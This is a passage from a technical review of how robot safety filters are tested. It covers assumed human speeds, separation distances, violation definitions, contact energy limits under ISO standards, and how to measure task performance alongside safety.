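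The arm in the table needs 0.23 s to react and stop, and a hand moving at 2.825 m/s would cover 65 cm in that time. The calculation allows 36.8 cm for a hand at 1.6 m/s and 18.4 cm for one at 0.8 m/s. Even the slowest student averaged 0.876 m/s when reaching from the lower button.

The students may have moved faster than workers would, because they had been told to hurry and the padded mock-up could not hurt them. But the reported speeds are still too low for setting a safety limit. They are averages over the whole reach, so the hand's peak speed was higher. The researchers also removed one man from each data set as a statistical outlier, including one who had averaged 3.559 m/s from the upper button. Removing him makes sense when estimating typical speed, but a safety limit must also cover unusually fast people.

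Experienced workers can exceed the limit too. Garnett and colleagues describe a 1987 study of 60 industrial workers by Pizatella and Moll, in which the average speed was 1.34 m/s with a standard deviation of 0.68 m/s. If the speeds followed a normal distribution, about a third of the workers would have exceeded 1.6 m/s. In *Safe Distance for Machinery Actuators*, Jensen and Stobbe (2016) found that reaching speed varies with the position of the buttons and their distance from the target, so a limit measured at one workstation may be wrong for another.

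Walking leaves a little more room. An ordinary adult pace is about 1.4 m/s, but someone in a hurry can easily exceed 1.6.

### Startled people

People also move without meaning to. Kirschner, Mayer and colleagues (2021), in *Expectable Motion Unit*, had 29 people take a quiz on a tablet while a robot arm moved nearby. The arm occasionally approached and stopped 0 to 25 cm from the tablet, moving at 0.25 m/s in one set of trials and 0.55 to 1 m/s in another. Two observers checked the videos for signs of startle or surprise, which were most common at the first approach, when participants weren't expecting the arm.

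The researchers used the later approaches to model how often people startle at each speed and distance. They then slowed the robot near people, aiming to keep startle reactions to 15% of approaches or fewer. In a test with 11 people, they report meeting this target at five of the six distances. At the closest distance, the arm moved at only 0.03 m/s, but one observer still saw a reaction in 25% of approaches and the other in 50%.

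Kirschner and colleagues did not measure how fast startled people moved, so these results can't show whether they exceed 1.6 m/s. The signs they counted included blinks and relieved smiles as well as shoulder jerks. But the results suggest that sudden movements depend partly on what the robot does and on whether people expect it. The model also leaves out the first approach, so it describes people who already know that the arm may come towards them, and a new worker's first surprise could be more dangerous.

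### Where people stand

Recordings of a workplace can show where people go as well as how fast they move. Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, used such recordings to choose the size of the protective field, the area in which a person's presence stops the robot. The field's radius R has to satisfy:

R ≥ v·t_r + v_h(t_r + v/a) + v²/(2a) + C

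Here v is the robot's speed, a its braking deceleration and t_r the reaction time. The human speed v_h is 1.6 m/s, and C covers intrusion and measurement error. A larger field lets the robot work faster, but more passers-by will walk into it and stop the robot. The best size therefore depends on how many people pass and where.

Bajrami and colleagues put cameras in two working robot cells at two companies and tracked people's positions over several production shifts. They replayed the recorded paths against several possible fields, counted how often each field would have stopped the robot, and chose the one that would lose the least working time. In one cell, the proposed radius was 1.435 m instead of 1.744 m. Productivity rose by an average of 9% across the two cells. The researchers call these values indicative because two cells are too few to represent factories in general.

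The method keeps the 1.6 m/s assumption everywhere, so someone who enters a rarely used area is no less protected. A person at that speed covers the missing 31 cm in about 0.19 s. Unless the old field was larger than necessary, the robot has to make up for this by moving more slowly or braking harder.

The recorded workers could not react to the new field. If the robot now keeps running when they stand 1.5 m away, some may get used to standing there, and the number of stops would then differ from the prediction. The recordings also don't test the assumed approach speed of 1.6 m/s. The same cameras could probably track how fast people approach, but Bajrami and colleagues leave that to future work.

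### Learning the limits from data

A fixed limit only divides human speeds into possible and impossible. Kim, Kirschner and colleagues (2020) argue in *Estimating probability of human hand intrusion for speed and separation monitoring* that discussing risk requires probabilities, and they calculate how likely a hand is to intrude given the robot's stopping time.

Engineers can also check a motion model against recordings of people moving. The model gives the region that a person's arm could reach in the next fraction of a second. If a recorded arm leaves that region, the model is wrong and the engineer has to enlarge the region. Including recordings of sport and dance makes the test harder than using bench work alone. A model that passes could still be wrong about movements that nobody recorded.

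Such a model can combine several simple limits. Suppose it limits a hand that starts at rest to a speed of 1.6 m/s and an acceleration of 10 m/s². In 0.23 s, the speed limit alone allows 37 cm of travel, and the acceleration limit alone allows 26 cm (½ × 10 × 0.23²). If both limits are right, the hand can't go further than 26 cm, so the robot can safely work closer than the speed limit alone would permit.

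Conformal prediction instead sets a margin from past errors. Suppose a program predicts where a hand will be 0.23 s from now. The engineer records n trials, finds the program's largest error in each one, and sorts these errors from smallest to largest. If the engineer will accept a probability δ that the margin is too small in a new trial, the margin is the kth smallest error, where:

k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up

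With 99 trials and δ = 5%, k is 95. If the 95th smallest error is 6 cm, the engineer adds a 6 cm margin around each prediction. The largest error in a new trial will then stay within the margin with a probability of at least 95%. (Using the largest error in each trial is important. If the program makes ten predictions a second and the margin covers only 95% of individual predictions, it will be too small about 30 times a minute.)

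This calculation doesn't require the errors to follow any particular distribution, but it needs many trials when δ, the failure probability, is very small: at least 999 for δ = 0.1%. The new trial must also be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that any ordering of the old and new trials would have been equally likely. A hundred trials with ten workers don't meet this condition for a trial with an eleventh worker, who may be quicker than all of them.

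### When the robot changes the people

Exchangeability can also fail because the margin changes how the robot moves, which in turn changes how people move. With a small margin, the arm works faster and closer to people, who may flinch more often or start reaching past it more quickly. Either way, the old errors no longer represent the new ones. Recordings made beside a stopped arm, like those of Thumm and colleagues, are especially vulnerable to this problem.

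Suppose workers begin to reach 50% faster and all prediction errors grow by half. The 6 cm margin now covers only the errors that used to be below 4 cm. If those made up 80% of the total, the failure rate has risen from 5% to 20%. The engineer can collect new data and increase the margin to 9 cm, but the arm will then stop earlier, which may change the workers' behaviour again. Updating the margin continuously helps with gradual changes, but the first unusually fast reach still happens before the update.

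It is hard to predict how people's behavior around a robot will change. Zhang and colleagues did not study whether their participants became more assertive or more hesitant around the arms, and leave this to a future user study. A filter can use a learned margin for efficiency and keep a wider, fixed limit as a backstop. Without that limit, it has the same weakness as the Deception Game car, which could fail when someone moved in a way it no longer guarded against.

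### Checking the limits in every trial

Testers can check the assumed limits in any trial with real participants, even if the trial's main purpose is something else:

1. Before the trial, list every assumption about people in a form that someone can measure.
2. Record the participants' movements with equipment that is separate from the filter's own sensors.
3. For each participant, compare the most extreme movements with the assumed limits.
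4. Report how often, by how much and for how long people exceeded each limit, and how many people did so.
5. Report violations separately.

The list should include more than speed. Thumm and colleagues also assume that nobody actively moves into a harmful contact, so that the impact speed never exceeds the robot's own speed. If a hand moving at 1.6 m/s met a robot arm coming towards it at 0.5 m/s, the impact speed would be 2.1 m/s. The hand would be within the speed limit but would break the assumption about contact.

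Measuring how fast people move requires equipment separate from the filter, because when the filter's sensors lose track of a hand, they can't record its speed. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes a test site at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with an independent measurement system. RIA, an American robotics industry body, has listed as under development a technical report on measuring speeds and positions for such tests.

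The time between readings affects the measured speed. If a camera taking ten readings a second shows a hand moving 16 cm between two of them, the average speed is 1.6 m/s, but the hand may have covered 12 cm of that in half the time, at 2.4 m/s. Very frequent readings can make the speed look too high. If two readings 0.01 s apart are each wrong by 1 cm in opposite directions, a motionless hand appears to move at 2 m/s. For the arm in the table, a better check is how far the hand moves towards the robot in any 0.23 s, because the separation formula depends on that distance. If the assumed limit is 1.6 m/s, any movement of more than 36.8 cm in that time exceeds it. Testers should keep unusually large values unless they can show that the equipment was at fault.

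Reporting exceedances and violations separately helps engineers to see what went wrong:

| Did someone exceed a limit? | Was there a violation? | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The result is consistent with the guarantee |
| Yes | No | The assumption was wrong, and the guarantee does not explain the safe outcome |
| No | Yes | The software is faulty, or an assumption about the robot or its sensors is wrong |
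| Yes | Yes | The guarantee did not apply, although the filter may also have a fault |

Suppose 20 people make 1,000 reaches, and three of them exceed the limit the filter assumes 12 times in total without a safety violation. A report of "no violations" would be true, but it would omit that the guarantee did not cover three of the 20 people.

The designer could respond by raising the assumed speed, which increases the required separation distance. To cover a reach at 2.825 m/s, the arm in the table would need 82 cm instead of 53 cm. Changing the workstation may require less extra distance. In Garnett and colleagues' study, people's average speed was over 40% lower from the waist-height button than from the shoulder-height one. The tester then has to record people's movements again, because either change could alter how they behave around the robot.

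## How are violations defined and counted, and how is contact tested?

Recording people's movements shows whether a filter's guarantee applied. Whether the filter then failed depends on which events count as violations. Researchers use at least four definitions: any contact between the robot and a person, contact above a force or energy limit, a separation smaller than the required distance, and a negative safety value. These definitions can disagree about whether the same encounter was a violation.

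### One encounter, four definitions

Suppose a robot arm moves at 1 m/s towards a worker's stationary hand. The arm has a blunt surface and an effective mass of 3 kg, which is the mass the hand would feel in a collision. The filter allows contact with up to 0.49 joules of kinetic energy, SARA shield's limit for a blunt surface and a hand. The arm carries 1.5 J at 1 m/s (½ × 3 × 1²), which exceeds the limit, but 0.375 J at 0.5 m/s, which is allowed.

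As in the first worktable example, the software works in steps of 0.1 s, and braking takes 0.5 m/s off the speed at the end of each step. The filter must allow for the hand moving towards the arm at 1.6 m/s. An arm moving at 1 m/s needs one step to slow to 0.5 m/s. In that step it travels 10 cm and the hand could travel 16 cm, so the safety value V at 1 m/s is the gap minus 26 cm. At 0.5 m/s, the arm can't break the energy limit, so V is positive.

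The arm starts 40 cm from the hand, where V is 14 cm. One step later, the gap is 30 cm and V is 4 cm. If the filter brakes now, the arm slows to 0.5 m/s in time and touches the hand with 0.375 J of energy. If the filter brakes one step late, V has fallen to −6 cm, but the arm still slows before it touches the hand. In a third version, the filter brakes late and the worker happens to pull the hand away.

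| Is it a violation? | Brakes on time, touches hand | Brakes late, touches hand | Brakes late, hand moves away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any contact | Yes | Yes | No |
| Contact above 0.49 J | No | No | No |
| Separation below required distance | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Negative safety value | No | Yes | Yes |

(The required distance here is the one that would let the arm stop 10 cm short of an approaching hand. It is 57 cm at 1 m/s and 31 cm at 0.5 m/s, so the arm is too close from the start.)

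Counting contacts records a violation in the first version of this encounter, where the filter did exactly what its designer intended, but none in the third, where it braked late. The energy definition also misses the late braking, even though the arm would have hit the worker's hand at full speed, with three times the permitted energy, if the hand had moved towards it at 1.6 m/s during the late step. A negative safety value reveals this danger by showing that the worker's safety depended on what the worker did next.

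The right definition of a violation depends on what the filter is supposed to guarantee. A filter that uses speed and separation monitoring fails if the arm is still moving inside the required distance, while one that permits gentle contact fails if the contact isn't gentle. V can be used for either type of filter, but a report has to state the failure set V is based on. If the designer of this arm had defined failure as coming within 10 cm of the hand, V would have been −17 cm at the start.

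### Depth and duration

A yes-or-no count treats a brief dip below zero like a long plunge. For their automated car, Leung and colleagues used two measures that separate them:

worst-case safety = the minimum of V(t) over the encounter

total safety = ∫ V(t) dt, over the times when V(t) is zero or less

Worst-case safety measures the depth of a violation. Total safety combines depth and duration, and equals zero if V never becomes negative. In the late-braking example, V is −6 cm at one reading. If that reading represents 0.1 s, the worst-case safety is −6 cm and the total safety is −0.6 cm·s. Another arm might hover near a hand for 3 s with V at −1 cm, for a worst-case safety of −1 cm and a total safety of −3 cm·s. The first arm's violation was deeper, but the second arm's lasted longer, which gave the worker more time to make a wrong move. A test report needs both measures because they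 can rank the same arms in opposite orders.

Both scores are only as accurate as the model used to compute V, and Leung and colleagues left the car's steering delay out of theirs. A tester can recompute V afterwards with a better model, but this may be slow. The original calculation took about 70 hours, even on a coarse grid with 9 to 13 points for each of its seven variables.

The permitted contact force also depends on how long the contact lasts. *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli, 2026), a review of the limits in the industrial standards, defines a transient contact as one that lasts less than 0.5 s. The permitted force for a transient contact is at least twice the limit for a slow, sustained one. If the sustained limit for a body part were 100 N and the transient limit 200 N, a push of 150 N would pass if it lasted 0.3 s and fail if it lasted 2 s.

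Testers also need a rule for where one violation ends and the next begins. Ghosh and colleagues counted time steps in collision, so a robot that got stuck against one obstacle could score worse than one that briefly hit ten. Counting separate episodes avoids this but ignores how long each one lasted. It also requires a minimum gap between episodes, because a flickering sensor can record one touch as several. The simplest solution is to report the number of episodes, their total duration and the worst moment of each.

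### Minutes of what?

A number of violations needs a denominator, and the obvious choice is the length of the test. But a robot can work for hours with nobody in reach. Consider two invented filters:

| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of operation | 10 | 10 |
| Hours with a hand within 1 m of the moving arm | 0.5 | 3 |
| Violations | 3 | 6 |
| Violations per hour of operation | 0.3 | 0.6 |
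| Violations per hour of close proximity | 6 | 2 |

Filter B has twice as many violations per hour of operation but a third as many per hour of close proximity. The rate per hour of operation measures how often this job puts someone in danger, while the rate per hour of close proximity measures how well the filter protects someone who is near the arm. If workers come closer because filter B lets the arm move smoothly, the extra violations are a consequence of using it, and reporting only the proximity rate would hide them.

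The denominator of a violation rate should also fit the hazard. A robot arm can drop a heavy part whenever it is carrying one, so a rate per minute of carrying makes sense. It can hit a hand only when one is nearby, so a rate per minute of close proximity is better. For fingers trapped during a handover, the rate should be per handover. A car on a racetrack is always near the edge, so a rate per minute of driving is enough.

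A rate per lap or per trial can mislead if a crash ends the run. Suppose two cars each attempt ten one-minute laps and crash in five of them, the first car always after 10 seconds and the second always after 50. Their crash rates per lap are equal, but the first car drives for 350 seconds in total and the second for 550, so the first crashes about 57% more often per minute.

"Close" has to mean the same thing for every filter in a comparison. If testers use each filter's own protective distance, a filter that assumes hands move slowly will have a smaller zone and therefore less recorded exposure. A fixed distance, such as the 1 m in the table, avoids this.

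### Measuring with something other than the filter

The easiest way to count violations, reading the filter's log, is circular because the fault that causes a violation can also keep it out of the log. For example, if a camera loses sight of a person's hand behind the robot's arm, the filter may fail to brake, and its log won't show the hand near the arm.

Counting violations with the filter's own sensors can make an improvement look like a setback. Suppose an arm has ten violations and the camera misses the hand in eight of them, so the log shows two. With a better camera, the filter prevents five of the ten, and the camera detects the hand in four of the remaining five. The log now shows four violations, twice as many as before, even though the true number fell from ten to five.

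The tester therefore needs ground truth, a separate and more trustworthy record of what happened. Testers often use motion capture, in which several cameras track markers on a person's body, but it isn't independent if the filter uses it too. Thumm and colleagues used a motion-tracking system to give SARA shield the person's position. If that system had misplaced a hand during the test with a live user, a score computed from the same data would have contained the same mistake.

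A separate measurement system also has weaknesses. Its clock must match the robot's, because a hand moving at 1.6 m/s travels 8 cm in 50 ms. The robot's arm may hide the markers just as it touches the person, so force sensors or high-speed video should record contacts as well. Measurements also have some error, so if the required gap is 10 cm and the system is accurate to 1 cm, a recorded gap of 9.5 cm might or might not be a violation. Testers can report such cases as undecided instead of counting them in the filter's favour.

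In simulation, the true positions are known. When the filter receives only noisy estimates of them, scoring the run against the true positions shows how many violations come from poor perception.

### Needless, missed and impossible interventions

A violation count doesn't show whether the filter was at fault, and an intervention count doesn't show whether it helped. Comparing the two records allows a tester to pick out three kinds of event:

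- In a needless intervention, the filter changes an action that would have caused no violation.
- In a missed intervention, the filter leaves an action alone, or acts too late, when a safe alternative was available.
- In an unpreventable violation, nothing the robot could have done would have avoided the event.

To identify a needless intervention, the tester has to know what would have happened without it. One method is to rerun the encounter in simulation from just before the filter acted, with the filter off and the person's recorded movements unchanged. This gives only an estimate, because the replayed person can't react to the robot's new movements.

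Judging the filter by the rerun also relies on hindsight. A filter that guards against the worst case brakes whenever a hand might lunge, though most hands don't. So the tester should also check whether a violation was possible within the assumed human limits. If it was, the guarantee required the braking, even though it turned out to be unneeded. If it wasn't, the filter was more cautious than its guarantee required, and a better design could avoid the delay.

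Testers can find missed interventions by computing V from independent measurements. In the late-braking example, V was 4 cm, and the next step at full speed would have taken it to −6 cm. The filter could have braked but didn't, so this counts as a missed intervention whether or not anyone was hurt.

No filter can prevent some violations. Someone may step out from behind a cabinet when the arm is already too close to stop, or move faster than the assumed limit. These violations still belong in the test report, on a separate line, because a person could get hurt. Moving the cabinet or slowing the arm near it may help. It is best to define "unpreventable" before the trial, because a designer who defines it afterwards will be tempted to make the definition too broad.

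### How hard does the robot hit?

Researchers can't hit participants to find out whether a contact is harmful, so they use instruments to measure how hard the robot hits. Separate studies with volunteers or tissue suggest how hard a hit must be to cause harm.

Zanella and colleagues derive the link between speed and force from a simple model in which the robot and the body part are two masses with a spring between them. The spring represents the flesh. The energy that compresses it is:

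E = ½ × (m_R × m_H)/(m_R + m_H) × v²

Here m_R is the effective mass of the robot, m_H that of the body part, and v the speed at which they meet. If the spring has stiffness k, the peak force F follows from E = F²/(2k).

Clamping is dangerous because a hand pressed against a table can't move away, so all of the robot arm's energy goes into compressing it. A free hand, with an effective mass of about 0.6 kg, gets knocked away. The arm in Thumm and colleagues' tests had an effective mass of 4.261 kg, so only about 12% of its energy would go into compressing a free hand. In this model, the peak force on a clamped hand is nearly three times as high as on a free hand at the same speed.

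Under the model, a person can also exceed an energy limit by hitting a stationary robot. If a free-moving hand hits the same arm at 1.6 m/s, the flesh absorbs about 0.67 J, more than the 0.49 J limit. SARA shield's guarantee excludes this case by assumption.

Thumm and colleagues tested clamping with a commercial device that measures force and imitates the stiffness of different body parts. The device is certified for the industrial specification on contact. They set up the filter as if a hand, lower arm, upper arm, chest or face were at the device's position, then let the robot press against the device. They ran this test five times for each combination of body part and tool shape (blunt, wedge, edge or sheet). None of the 100 measurements exceeded its limit.

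These tests show that the filter slows the arm enough when it has the person's position and has correctly identified that clamping is possible. Because the researchers entered the body part's position by hand, the tests don't show whether the filter would have found it. They also don't test how the filter decides between clamped and free contact. That decision matters a great deal for sharp tools, because treating a clamped hand as free would allow an edge to carry almost 19 times too much energy. To rule out clamping, the filter can check that the gap is wider than the body part, using measurements that cover 95% of people. Thumm and colleagues assume that someone will tell the system about an unusually large user.

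The tests also included a reaction to contact, separate from the energy limit. A force sensor on the tool detected the contact, and the robot reacted within 100 ms to stop the pressure from building up. The energy limit controls only the initial impact, so a robot without this reaction might pass on impact but fail on the pressure that follows.

For free contact, the researchers let the arm hit a pendulum and measured how high it swung. The height gives the energy:

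energy = mass × 9.81 m/s² × rise in height

A 2 kg pendulum that rises by 2 cm has gained about 0.39 J. The researchers tested the filter at five energy limits between 0.1 and 0.7 J, using pendulums from 1.1 to 6.1 kg, with five hits per combination. They left out the heaviest pendulum at the highest limit to protect the robot. In all 145 hits, the pendulum gained less energy than the limit.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because the energy the pendulum gains is only a lower bound on the energy the robot had. If their masses are equal, the pendulum gains all of the robot's energy in a perfectly elastic collision, but only a quarter of it if the two move off together. A reading of 0.25 J could therefore come from a robot carrying anywhere from 0.25 to 1 J. Thumm and colleagues assumed elastic collisions, but they note that readings at higher speeds were well below the limit, which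 might mean that the assumption was wrong. Measuring the arm's speed directly at the moment of impact would settle the question.

### How hard is too hard?

The table gives SARA shield's energy limits for a hand, with the speed at which an arm of 4.261 kg would reach each one.

| Surface | Clamped hand: limit (J) | Clamped hand: speed (m/s) | Free hand: limit (J) | Free hand: speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
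| Blunt | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
| Wedge | 0.05 | 0.15 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| Edge | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.375 | 0.42 |
| Sheet | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.9 | 0.65 |

The energy limit for an edge moving towards a clamped hand is 0.02 J, about a twenty-fifth of the limit for a blunt surface. At 0.25 m/s, a speed that industrial practice often treats as safe, this arm would carry 0.13 J, more than six times the limit for an edge.

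In the table, the energy limit for a wedge hitting a free hand is four times the limit for a blunt surface, even though the wedge is sharper, because the limits describe different kinds of harm. The blunt limits come from a draft of the industrial standard and are based on studies of pain, while the limits for sharp shapes come from laboratory tests of skin damage. A 1.9 J blow from the wedge may leave the skin intact and still hurt.

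The main pain study behind the standard took place at the University of Mainz. According to Zanella and colleagues, researchers there pressed on 29 parts of the body in 100 healthy adults to find out when pressure became painful. The pressing was slow, so the study didn't measure blows. The standard's authors extended the results to brief impacts by at least doubling the permitted force, on the basis of other evidence that tissue tolerates short loads better. Because energy rises with the square of force, doubling the force limit quadruples the energy limit. (That probably accounts for the 0.12 J quoted earlier for a blunt surface and a clamped hand, which is a quarter of the 0.49 J in Thumm and colleagues' table.)

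Other researchers have tested impacts on volunteers. Park, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Assessment of pressure pain thresholds in collisions with collaborative robots*, measured when collisions became painful for 90 Korean men, testing 15 places on the body three times each. They assumed that pain begins before even mild injury. If this is right, a limit set at the onset of pain also prevents injury, and researchers can find that limit without injuring anyone. Han, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Assessment of Pain Onset and Maximum Bearable Pain Thresholds*, pressed slowly on 29 parts of the body in 40 healthy men and recorded both the first pain and the most each man could bear.

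The volunteers in these two studies were all men, and those in the Mainz study were all healthy. None of the three samples can show how much a limit should change for a worker with arthritis or thin skin. Pain is also subjective, and Thumm and colleagues note that results vary widely between studies but seem to support the standard's limits for blunt, clamped contact.

The assumption that pain comes before injury is least convincing for sharp objects. Thumm and colleagues cite laboratory tests in which the standard's limits were too high to prevent skin damage from edged tools on a clamped hand. Researchers can't ethically test when a volunteer's skin breaks, so they use substitutes. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety* describes collision tests on pig skin, which has similar properties to human skin. For SARA shield's sharp limits, Thumm and colleagues assume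 that human skin behaves like the dewclaws (small upper toes of an animal) used in one set of tests. Those tests concerned hand injuries, but the filter also uses the resulting limits for the arms and chest.

Much of the evidence on more serious injuries comes from impact experiments on dead bodies. Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that most impact experiments have used the bodies of older adults. These experiments give very uncertain estimates of injury risk, and researchers have had to develop scaling rules to apply the results to younger people.

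A robot passes a contact test by staying below a set limit. That limit is based on studies of other people or pigs, so how well it protects a particular worker depends on how well those findings apply to that worker.

### What the industrial standards require

ISO 10218-2 is the international standard for robot workplaces. ISO (2025) published the current edition in February 2025, and it was still in force in December 2026. European countries have until March 2027 to withdraw conflicting national standards. ISO/TS 15066, the specification that ISO (2016) published for robots that share a workspace with people, is also still current, though ISO marked it for revision in June 2025.

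The new edition of ISO 10218-2 takes over most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, describe this as a normative integration, which means that the content has become part of the standard's formal requirements. That is true of the requirements but not of the numbers. The contents list in BSI's *BS EN ISO 10218-2:2025* (2025), the identical British edition, shows how the parts differ in status:

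| Part of the standard | Subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Clause 5.14.6 | Power and force limiting | Requirement |
| Clause 6.3.3 | Verifying and validating limits on contact with the body | Requirement |
| Annex L | Separation distance | Requirement |
| Annex M | Limits for sustained and brief contact | Guidance |
| Annex N | How to validate applications that limit power and force | Guidance |

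A company that relies on gentle contact must verify that its robot stays within suitable limits, but the published limits and test procedure are guidance. Zanella and colleagues report that Annex M repeats the contact limits of ISO/TS 15066 unchanged, so a tester can use either document.

Contact tests should measure force and pressure, both at the first impact and during any squeeze that follows. Pressure matters because the same force does more damage over a smaller area. A force of 50 N over 1 cm² gives 50 N/cm², but on an edge with an area of 0.1 cm² it gives 500 N/cm².

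A separate document, ISO/PAS 5672, describes how to take the measurements. ISO (2023) wrote it to help people apply Annex N and ISO/TS 15066. It covers pinching, crushing and impact, along with instrument calibration and reporting. For impacts, the instrument can have a moving part that recoils like a free limb. A fixed instrument behaves like a clamped limb, so the tester has to convert its readings. The new standard does not list ISO/PAS 5672 or ISO/TS 15066 as compulsory references. It does list ISO 13855, the standard on human approach speeds, but in the 2010 edition rather than the 2024 edition.

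These documents apply to the whole installation. The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because only an application can be safe for collaboration. ANSI, the American standards institute, makes the same point in its description of a US report on contact tests, which warns against treating a force-limited robot as safe "out of the box". The same arm may be harmless with a foam gripper but dangerous with a screwdriver. According to *Pressure and force measurement of machines, robots, and mobile robots*, specialists from the Danish Technological Institute visit the customer, identify the most critical collision and trapping points, and test the robot with its tool and workpiece. They use the methods in ISO/PAS 5672 and compare the results with the limits in ISO/TS 15066.

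The standard covers working adults in workplaces that exclude the public. It doesn't apply to care robots, household robots or service robots that the public can approach, so a tester can't assume that its contact limits are safe for a child or a frail patient.

Test points are harder to choose when the robot runs a learned policy. A conventional factory robot repeats the same path, so a tester can list the places where it might trap a hand and measure the contact at each one. A robot with a learned policy may approach from a new direction every time, at any speed the filter allows, and its usual movements may never come close to the worst contact the filter permits. The tester therefore has to drive the arm at the filter's limit, with the sharpest tool and in the positions where the arm's effective mass is highest.

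## How is task performance measured alongside safety?

A robot will pass every contact test if its filter never lets it move, and some real safety rules come close to this. Thumm and colleagues simulated a rule from the draft industrial standard. It stops the arm whenever any part of a person is within 1.17 m of the arm's base. The rule is provably safe under their assumptions, but when they ran it against their 30 recordings of people at work, the arm covered on average only 6.8% of the path it would have covered with no filter. With SARA shield, which is also provably safe under those assumptions, the arm covered more than 92%. Counting only violations would not have revealed this difference. Overcaution also hurt the performance of a car in *Deception Game*, which usually ran out of time.

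### Two outcomes from the same trials

Safety and performance figures need to come from the same trials. Otherwise a tester could measure safety at a cautious setting and speed at a faster one, and publish two good results that no single setting of the filter achieves together.

Even at one setting, separate averages for safety and task completion don't show how often the two occur together. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) added a barrier filter to a learned policy that controlled a simulated robot arm. The arm had to complete a task without moving a nearby object by more than 1 mm, which counted as a collision. The table shows the results of 1,600 runs with and without a version of the filter that guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm.

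| Outcome | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Task done, no collision | 15.1% | 52.9% |
| Task done, collision | 44.9% | 8.7% |
| Task not done, no collision | 1.5% | 21.9% |
| Task not done, collision | 38.5% | 16.5% |

The overall success rate hardly changed (60.0% without the filter and 61.6% with it), but the share of runs that were both successful and safe more than tripled. The share that were safe but unfinished rose from 1.5% to 21.9%, and in a workplace somebody would have to finish those jobs. Readers couldn't have worked out these shares from the totals alone, because with a success rate of 61.6% and a collision rate of 25.2%, the share of runs that were both successful and safe could be anywhere between 36.4% and 61.6%.

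### The main measures

| Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|
| Success rate | Trials completed ÷ trials started |
| Completion time | Time from the start until the task is done |
| Progress | Path covered with the filter ÷ path covered without it in the same time |
| Robot or human idle time | Time that partner spends inactive ÷ total time |
| Functional delay | Time between the end of one partner's action and the start of the other's ÷ total time |
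| Intervention share | Control steps in which the filter changes the action ÷ all control steps |
| Size of the change | Square root of the average squared difference between the proposed and executed actions |

Task success needs a careful definition because a single measure can be misleading. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) compared filters over 15,000 seconds of simulated pick-and-place work beside a replayed person. The method that completed the most laps, 994, swerved around the person without slowing its planned path. It reached only 62.91% of the points on that path and strayed into the person's workspace.

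Idle time can show where a job stalls, but not always why. In an assembly task in *A Modular Framework for Flexible Planning in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2024), the robot was idle for 30.8% of the time and the person for 24.3%. The robot spent much of its idle time waiting for the person and some of it processing camera images. To measure how much idle time a filter causes, a tester has to compare trials with the filter on and off.

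Two filters can rank in opposite order on intervention share and on the size of the change. Suppose an operator asks for 1 m/s over ten control steps. An abrupt filter halves the speed in two of the steps, while a gentle one reduces it by 0.1 m/s in all ten. Both filters shorten the arm's travel by the same distance. The abrupt filter has an intervention share of 20% and a root-mean-square change of 0.22 m/s, while the gentle one has 100% and 0.10 m/s. Oh and colleagues used the size of the change in their racing study.

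A high intervention share doesn't necessarily mean poor performance. *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control* (2026) tested a filter for a pilot who shares control with an automatic assistant. When the assistant was faulty, the filter was active 67–100% of the time, yet the tracking error stayed within 14% of the pilot's error without assistance. With no filter, the same faults raised the error by 8–77%. The share also depends on what the operator does. In the physical test in *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching*, operators deliberately steered towards the wrong switch, and the filter changed 8.45% of commands in one arrangement and 26.78% in another. Part of that difference may reflect how long the operators spent near the boundary.

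### Asking people how it went

Fluency is how smoothly a person and a robot coordinate their actions. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, as in *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025), where people carried an object with a robot. *Intuitive and Efficient Human-robot Collaboration via Real-time Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2022) cites work by Hoffman that found strong correlations between these ratings and both idle time and functional delay. Timings can therefore serve as a partial check on the ratings.

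Researchers usually measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire in which participants rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they think they did. The rating of their own performance is an opinion, so it can't replace a measured success rate.

People can notice differences in how a robot moves that don't show up in their workload scores. Lopez, Aycard and colleagues (2026), in *Safe, Fluent and Acceptable Motion Generation and Execution for Human–Robot Interaction*, had 111 people interact with a robot arm that either slowed down or sped up while avoiding them, at a short or a long distance. Average workload on the NASA-TLX questionnaire was between 2.38 and 2.56 in all four conditions, with no significant differences. But people rated the arm as significantly more hesitant, weaker and rougher when it slowed down.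 Many safety filters slow a robot near people, so a tester who relied on NASA-TLX alone could miss a reason workers dislike a filter.

### How failures distort completion time

Many studies average completion time over successful trials only, which favors a method that fails the hard ones. Suppose two filters attempt the same ten jobs, six easy and four hard, with a time limit of 180 s. Filter A completes all ten, while Filter B is slower on the easy jobs and runs out of time on the hard ones.

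| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| Six easy jobs | 60 s each | 70 s each |
| Four hard jobs | 150 s each | Not finished at 180 s |
| Success rate | 100% | 60% |
| Average over successful trials | 96 s | 70 s |
| Average with failures counted as 180 s | 96 s | 114 s |
| Total time ÷ jobs completed | 96 s | 190 s |

Filter B was slower on every job, but the average over successful trials makes it look 26 s faster. The other two averages correct this. The success rate also has to count time-outs as failures, because discarding them as incomplete data would give filter B a 100% success rate.

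*Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) reports a user study that counted time-outs as failures and excluded failed trials from the completion times. This is acceptable if readers see both the failures and the completion times and know how the researchers calculated them. *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution* (2026) also averages over successful trials, and states that the result is not the expected time per attempt.

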